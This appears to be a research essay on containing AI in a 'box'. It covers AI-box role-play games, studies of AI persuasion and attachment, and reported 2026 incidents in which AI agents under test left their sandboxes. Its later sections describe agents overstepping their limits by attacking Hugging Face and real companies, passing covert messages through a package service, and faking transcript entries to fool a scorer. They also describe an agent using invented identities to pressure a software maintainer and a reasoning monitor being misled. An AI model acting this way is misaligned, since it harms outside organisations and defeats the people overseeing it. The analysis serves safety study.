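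Finally, nobody ran a control condition. A proper experiment might recruit strangers, pay them a meaningful sum for holding out, and randomly assign some of them to an AI player who only asks to leave. Comparing that group's release rate with the others' would show how much the persuasion mattered. In the role-playing forum thread that Byzantine Laser opened, Arenamontanus said someone ought to do the experiment properly, without the secrecy and ideally in a peer-reviewed paper. He thought it was hard to get the right people to spend time on it because many researchers in AI ethics had already convinced themselves of the answer.

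The role-plays show only that at least a few people who sincerely expected to keep the AI in its box let it out after a few hours of text conversation with another human. This gives anyone who feels sure of refusing a reason to doubt that confidence. AI players can also be overconfident. Before his two losses in September 2013, Tuxedage put his chances of winning at 90 and 85 percent, while the gatekeepers put them at 2 percent and below 1 percent.

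Both of those gatekeepers said afterward that Tuxedage could beat most people, though each had paid $300 to play, and Tuxedage himself wondered whether they were justifying the expense. Alexei thought he would have lost under the usual rules. He had insisted that he, not the AI player, decide the facts of the fictional world. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people would die for every day of delay, Alexei could answer that nobody died in this world. A real keeper can't change the facts, but he can check the AI's claims against sources it doesn't control.

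### How a real keeper's job differs

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* finds the results suspect because prison guards so rarely let anyone talk his way out. Yudkowsky supposedly escapes about half the time in the role-plays, but if the police locked him up, he almost certainly couldn't persuade a guard to free him within a few hours. The prison record supports this point.

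But a guard would have to break the law to release a prisoner, however persuasive the prisoner was, while Yudkowsky specified that the gatekeeper has the right to release the AI. This makes the gatekeeper more like a parole board, as another user in Byzantine Laser's thread pointed out, and parole boards regularly release people after hearing their case. Unlike the gatekeeper, though, a parole board also has a file on the prisoner's past and reports from people who have watched him for years.

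At an AI company, the engineer who questions a model may have no authority over its release, while someone else decides whether it is safe enough to connect to the outside world. One commenter on Datawitch's account thought that the staff who make such decisions were too confident that nobody could persuade them to approve the wrong model. A laboratory can make their job easier by having them judge test results instead of talking to the model.

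Colleagues should usually make release harder, because a keeper who can ask someone else for advice may hear what is wrong with an argument that seemed irresistible. Byzantine Laser expected the AI's success rate to drop sharply with three researchers in the room. In 2002, Yudkowsky proposed versions in which the AI player must convince a whole committee, or can talk secretly to each member, but he said he had no time to run them. The version with secret conversations would be the more worrying test, because the AI might find the weakest keeper and use that person to influence the others.

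Procedures also slow the exchange down. In one of the games above, the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucrat. He told the AI player that the law forbade a test, or left to check with someone and came back with another question. The AI player complained that everything took three times as long, and lost after two hours and 20 minutes.

By then, though, the AI had obtained access to the databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had gotten tiny robots it designed released into the atmosphere. None of this counted as an escape under Yudkowsky's rules, because the gatekeeper had never agreed to let the AI out. A real AI with those concessions would have little need for the gatekeeper's agreement. The game therefore makes an AI's task look harder than it is, since a real keeper can fail by granting a series of requests that each seem reasonable, as staff did at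 Dannemora.

A real AI would also have more time to persuade its keeper. Datawitch imagined having to play the game for an eight-hour shift every day. That comes to four two-hour conversations a day, or 920 in a working year of 230 days. If each carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of release, the chance of at least one release in the year would be about 60 percent. The conversations wouldn't be independent, though, because a keeper who has heard the same plea a hundred times may stop noticing it or may have grown fond of the AI.

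Keepers who work in shifts can sleep on a decision and talk to people who aren't trying to influence them. Shifts also give the AI several people to persuade, and it needs only one if each has the power to release it. A real keeper can also walk away from the terminal, which the game's rules forbid for at least two hours. But the game excludes real bribes, and money was the most common motive among the American spies Herbig studied. An AI that could arrange a payment, or credibly promise one, would have an inducement that the people playing the AI could not use.

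## Can AI systems talk people round better than people can?

In text conversations, they can. Humans played the AI in the role-plays, but language models have since proved more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid volunteers for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell volunteers whether their partner was human.

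The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders added to the ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and how many more the AI added.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points added | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
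| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional charity canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Four of the debaters were world champions, the debaters chose the proposals themselves, and every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching also let the debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, the best individual among the first four groups added an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Among volunteers who started out opposed to a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

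Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a human.

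When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 percent for Claude and 35.4 percent for humans. But people who took the quiz alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong, so Claude's arguments added about 15 wrong answers per hundred questions and the humans' added about eight. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the humans overall, but it too was better at misleading people.

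In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 had a large lead over human debaters when it was given personal information about its opponent, but only a small one, which could easily have been chance, when it wasn't. The published version covered 900 people, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives its result as an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of persuading the opponent. If a human debater had an even chance of doing so, GPT-4 would have about a 64 percent chance.

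*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier studies disagreed on whether AI or people persuade better, largely because they tested persuasion in different settings. Some comparisons were also unfair to the humans. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 points on the study's scale and human advocates by 0.135, but the humans appeared only in videos of a minute or less and couldn't answer objections.

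### What made the models persuasive

Most of the AI's lead over the debaters came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

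A laboratory could impose the same limit on a boxed AI. Staff would lose little if they only needed short answers to test questions, but a great deal if they wanted long reports. Even with the limit, the AI would be as persuasive as a champion debater.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues.

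| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which draft reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose the replies. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. So a model can be very persuasive without being the largest or newest, if someone has trained it for that.

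The larger study's result on tailoring conflicts with that of the GPT-4 debates. It is better evidence, because the debates numbered only 150 per condition and left a very wide margin of error. But both studies gave the model only limited information about each person. Neither tested an AI that had talked to the same keeper every day for months, which would know far more about him.

The more persuasive the models were, the less accurate their claims tended to be. Across all the models in the 2025 study, 81 percent of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims,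 because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

The volunteers in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether volunteers felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A keeper could check the claims against other sources, but checking 37 of them would take much longer than the conversation did.

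Emotional pressure seems to matter less than volume. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the model was no more effective on policy questions when told to use these tactics than when given only the goal.

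Results also varied by subject. On health, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely to strengthen people's existing beliefs than one-sided information cards were. A model's skill at arguing about immigration or investments therefore may not carry over to arguing for its own release.

### Opinions, small actions and broken rules

An AI might persuade a keeper to change his opinion, take some small action, or break a rule when doing so would harm him. Changing his opinion is enough if he has the authority to release the AI, as the gatekeeper does in the role-plays, but if he has orders not to release it, the AI has to persuade him to break them.

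Most of the experiments measure opinions, and the changes fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study, found the opposite over a shorter period. After 53 people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot, the resulting shift in their judgements was larger two weeks later, though their views on punishment didn't change.

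Other studies measure real but low-stakes actions. In the last of the 2026 experiments, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, which worked so well for changing opinions, was the least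 effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. A model's score on opinion tests may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can persuade a keeper to act.

People will also do small favours for a machine that asks. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people could choose whether to switch off a robot they had just been talking to. More of them left it on when it objected, but they were free to leave it on and lost nothing by doing so.

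None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk a trained employee into knowingly breaking standing orders. Such a test would be hard to run ethically, since a realistic version would have to put people's jobs at risk. The nearest equivalent is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), though its volunteers were not under orders to refuse. An AI with a hidden goal got its way in 65.4 percent of their decisions, including one about access to files, and in 30.4 percent when a second AI privately warned them.

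*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) also tested whether an AI can get secrets out of people by telephone. The researchers gave volunteers some sensitive information, and the volunteers then took three calls from an AI trying to obtain it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes the disclosure rate in that study as substantial. However, because the researchers had supplied the secrets, giving one away did the volunteers no harm.

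The best evidence on trained staff comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or hand over a password. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test on 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. The AI may have done no better than the professionals because it couldn't answer questions or pile up claims in an email as it could in a conversation.

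Training helps somewhat. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received continuous training for a year, and the success rate of phishing emails fell from 8.5 percent in January to about 4.2 percent in the last quarter. Even so, at least 35.5 percent of employees fell for one or more emails during the year. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), another large workplace study, half the participants saw a training page whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing email. Of these, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half who never saw the page.

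These employees were fooled and did not choose to break a rule, so we can learn little from phishing about how well they would resist an open request. But a deceived keeper can let an AI out just as a disloyal one can. Staff at Wandsworth released a prisoner because they obeyed a forged bail order.

### Attachment without a plan

One trained employee broke his employer's rules on behalf of an AI and lost his job for it. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how he began to suspect that LaMDA was sentient while talking to it, and became convinced as the conversations continued.

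Lemoine took his evidence to Google, where a vice president and the head of responsible innovation rejected it. He then went public and published transcripts of the conversations. Fortune (2022) reported that Google put him on leave for violating its confidentiality policy. Lemoine also put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer. He said the chatbot had asked for one and he only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google fired him that July and said, in a statement quoted by Red Herring, that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. The South China Morning Post reported that he still believed he was right.

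Lemoine was in a position much closer to a keeper's than any volunteer in the experiments was, because his employer had assigned him to examine the system and he had to follow confidentiality rules. Burtell and Woodside call LaMDA's persuasion of him inadvertent, and nothing suggests that LaMDA planned to win him over. A model can apparently persuade someone in this way by producing humanlike text about its feelings, without having any goal.

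But Lemoine is a single case, and nobody has published how many other Google employees talked to LaMDA at length and kept the transcripts confidential. His superiors reviewed his evidence and were not persuaded. LaMDA itself stayed at Google, and Lemoine released only transcripts, which one person could do without anyone's approval.

A much larger group of people became attached to GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and users campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o". Some called the old model a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and described its successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. The company later announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February 2026.

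Many of the campaigners had practical complaints. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and were angry that it had vanished without notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 of 1,482 posts (27 percent). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that 6,262 concerned collective action.

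The campaign succeeded for a while without needing any request from GPT-4o. The model's users put pressure on the company, which changed its decision, presumably because it didn't want to lose subscribers. The campaign shows that people who have no power over a model can influence those who do. It doesn't show that attached users would do anything risky, because posting a complaint is free and breaks no rule. If a laboratory let thousands of customers talk to a boxed AI, it might find it harder to switch the AI off, even if every keeper stayed loyal.

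### Average skill and the weakest keeper

There may be a limit to how persuasive any AI can become. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 points. The newer models in the 2026 experiments shifted it by an average of 13.9 points, which shows no obvious jump from progress in AI, although the two studies used different issues and methods. Some theories of communication also suggest a limit to how much people can be persuaded.

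People can also refuse, and they learn from experience. Claude's lead over the human persuaders in the quiz began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of agreement with its later advice dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human partner made no difference.

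A keeper would also know that the AI might try to persuade him. The volunteers in most of these studies didn't know that their partner had been told to persuade them, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were persuaded less when this was disclosed.

All of this is reassuring about the average keeper, but if any keeper can release the AI, it needs to persuade only one. Suppose 1 keeper in 200 would comply if the AI talked to them for long enough. The chance that at least one of 100 keepers would comply is then 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent.

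If 1 keeper in 200 would give in to an AI, a laboratory with 100 keepers would have a 39 percent chance that at least one of them would. Having ten keepers instead would cut the chance to about 5 percent. Keeping 100 but screening out half of those who would give in would cut it only to 22 percent. The figure of 1 in 200 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If keepers gave in as often as courts convicted English prison officers over relationships with prisoners in 2025, the chance for 100 keepers would be about 7 percent a year.

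In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signatures mostly among people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as mobilising the already sympathetic. A boxed AI might therefore get further by appealing to a keeper who already thinks it deserves better treatment than by trying to convert a sceptic. Lemoine's colleagues disagreed with him, but that did not stop him from publishing.

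Finding that keeper takes patience and many conversations, which an AI can supply more cheaply than a human persuader can. It could also stay accurate for months and lie only when the lie mattered, and so avoid the loss of trust that Claude suffered in the quiz. We can't tell from the experiments how well this would work, because most of their conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs to be tested.

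Requiring two keepers to agree would help a great deal, but how much depends on who chooses the pair. If the laboratory randomly divides its 100 keepers into 50 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair would comply is about 1 in 800. If any two of the 100 can release the AI together, the chance that at least two would comply is about 9 percent. Both figures assume that the keepers decide independently, which is doubtful when the same AI is talking to all of them.

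## What has happened when capable AI systems met real barriers?

In 2026, AI models in test environments attacked real people and organisations on the open internet. In the best-documented cases, the models reached the internet through software flaws, a connection staff had left open by mistake, or access testers had given them on purpose, and none did so by persuading the people overseeing them.

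All of these cases arose in cybersecurity tests. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to tell it to break into something, and usually switches off the filters that stop the public version from doing so. The sandbox therefore has to keep a model that was told to attack computers from attacking any that aren't part of the test.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who later helped investigate, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each agent had to attack a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. She said the weakness often isn't serious enough to lead to the flag, which makes the task impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),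 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no internet access, and they weren't supposed to communicate. But they could install software packages from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally, and Artifactory had an internet connection for fetching those packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to make it send requests to the internet.

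The agents also used Artifactory to send each other messages. An agent with permission to install packages could create a directory there, and other agents could read the directory's name, so they put their messages in the names. Lampson described much the same method in 1973, when he listed a shared file among the ways a confined program could pass on data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

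The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and collected login details. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Most of the agents already had a way to get their flags, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, though OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack didn't improve the scores.

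Giving each agent its own sandbox should have limited the damage from any one discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one gets out, but on average only about one does. If that agent can post instructions for the others, all 1,200 can get out. Something similar happened at Hugging Face. One agent found a way to make a server return unrelated data, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to use it.

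Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and did not take part. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, but did so after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

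By 4 July the agents had crashed Artifactory by overloading it. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response didn't know about the board, and the tests resumed. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board.

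OpenAI may also have received a more general warning that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack.

Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI set off an investigation, and a day later the company found that the attackers were its own agents.

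OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. Still, the failure resembles the one at Clinton prison, where the bed checks would have worked if officers had carried them out.

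The agents also made the evidence less reliable. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, so they developed ways to falsify it, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. But the investigators had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

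### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted the AI company Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents from those runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

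In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

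The break-ins took little skill. The models exploited weak passwords and other basic security flaws, yet neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can't treat this as an escape rate, because four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and it is unclear how many of all the runs had a live connection.

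The count also left out a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts that its search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Like many releases in error from prison, the incident went unrecorded until someone looked for it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

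Anthropic has also changed its explanation of why the models attacked real targets. In July it said they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, since it rested on what the models had said they believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless about causing harm.

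Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Internet access given on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access for downloading tools, so no model escaped from its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent used that access against real people or organisations. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

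In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI's security team caught the agent because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no live monitoring designed for these tests.

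It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says the AI went beyond its assignment but didn't break any explicit prohibition.

### A harder wall

In December 2026 AISI reported tests of two newer models against a much stronger barrier, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that it had built with the security company SpecterOps. The network had strong security controls and no planted way in. A model started on a computer attached to the network, without a login, and had to take control of the section that held the simulated company's research.

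AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months preparing the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

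The conditions favoured the models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with a set of Windows defences that didn't work well in the simulation. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A mistake by staff helped the attacker here too, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

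Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, and every run targeted the same network.

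### Which human failures have appeared so far

The incidents fit fairly well into categories taken from prisons and secret facilities.

| How the barrier failed | Human example | AI incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wall | Matt and Sweat cut through the backs of their cells | OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory |
| Administrative error | Prisons release people by mistake | Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection |
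| Misused permitted channel | Prisoners at ADX Florence wrote to extremists | Agents used the internet access that AISI had given them; OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package service |
| Turned keeper | Joyce Mitchell smuggled in hacksaw blades | None in these incidents |

The comparison with prisons is weakest for administrative error. A prison that frees a docile man by mistake may harm nobody. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack whatever stood between them and the flag, so leaving a connection open was much more dangerous.

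These models won over no keepers, but they met hardly any, so we can infer little about how well keepers would resist. The tests ran automatically, with nobody at a terminal to persuade. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured did refuse, but that person was guarding a software project and had no power to release the AI. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

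One kind of automated monitor did worse when Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. This kind reads a model's chain of thought after the event, looking for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour, but a laboratory that replaces its human keepers with AI monitors would still have to worry about persuasion.

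An AI trying to win over a human keeper would first need to find out who its keepers were, and that may not be hard. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

### What the models were after

Nothing in these incidents suggests that a model had escape as a goal in itself. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. In the three it reported in July, it also found no attempt by a model to copy itself out. AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete the exercise.

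OpenAI's agents are a slightly harder case because some stopped working on their own tasks and collected login details and access for the group, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests. Most of this work was still aimed at fooling the scorer.

Recapture makes up for many prison failures because an escaped prisoner has to stay free to benefit from his escape. It is of little help with these models, which needed only to reach something outside and use it. By the time OpenAI stopped its agents, they had copied Hugging Face's data.

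The motive suggests one way to reduce attempts. Of the tasks discussed on the OpenAI agents' message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Similarly, Mellow and his co-authors found that prison escapes often followed bad news, such as a refusal of parole. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. It could also remove impossible tasks from its tests, although task designers can't always tell which ones are impossible.

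### Were these just weak boxes?

There is a good case that the July incidents show only what happens in a badly built box. None of the environments was air-gapped. OpenAI's agents could reach a service with its own internet connection, Anthropic's models were online by accident, and AISI's were online by design. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

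The models also lacked protections that their developers apply to the public versions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI's supervision for relying on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks a developer should reassess the risk each time a long-running agent gains a new capability, and decide whether the task should continue. OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to do this, in late May and on 27 June.

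### Would better boxes last?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that a company can harden its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

OpenAI's attempt to repair Artifactory supports her view. The security team closed the route it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilt service was ready. Zero Energy also supports her view, because it failed the first time its designers used it, and they had expected it to last much longer.

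But Cotra's argument applies better to hardening a service than to removing it. A more capable model may find a flaw in a hardened package service, but it can't exploit a service that has been removed. Zero Energy imitated a company network, which needs logins, shared servers and connections between departments. A box for an AI could do without most of these. AISI was able to run Zero Energy with the internet off because the task didn't require a connection.

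Removing services, however, makes tests harder to set up and less realistic. Without Artifactory, OpenAI's staff would have had to load software into each sandbox in advance or carry it in, and AISI gave its agents internet access in July because human attackers have it. A laboratory under pressure to get realistic results will be tempted to restore the connection.

We also don't know how the newest models would do against strong containment with alert defenders. OpenAI wasn't running its best monitors in July, and nobody was defending Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the December result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. Defenders can use AI too, and OpenAI plans to have its models test its sandboxes continuously.

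If Cotra is right about the six months, a box could still be useful for that long. Babcock and colleagues never meant containment to be permanent, and a laboratory could rebuild its box for each new model. But it would have to finish each box before the model arrived. AISI needed five months to prepare a network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in a little over five hours in its fastest run.

Cotra would rather change what the models try to do, and wants companies and governments to agree on minimum standards that remove models' motive to cheat. Progress has been uneven. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But AISI found in September that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks, such as planting malicious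 code in a package, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

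## What can a record of rare escapes tell us about a stronger adversary?

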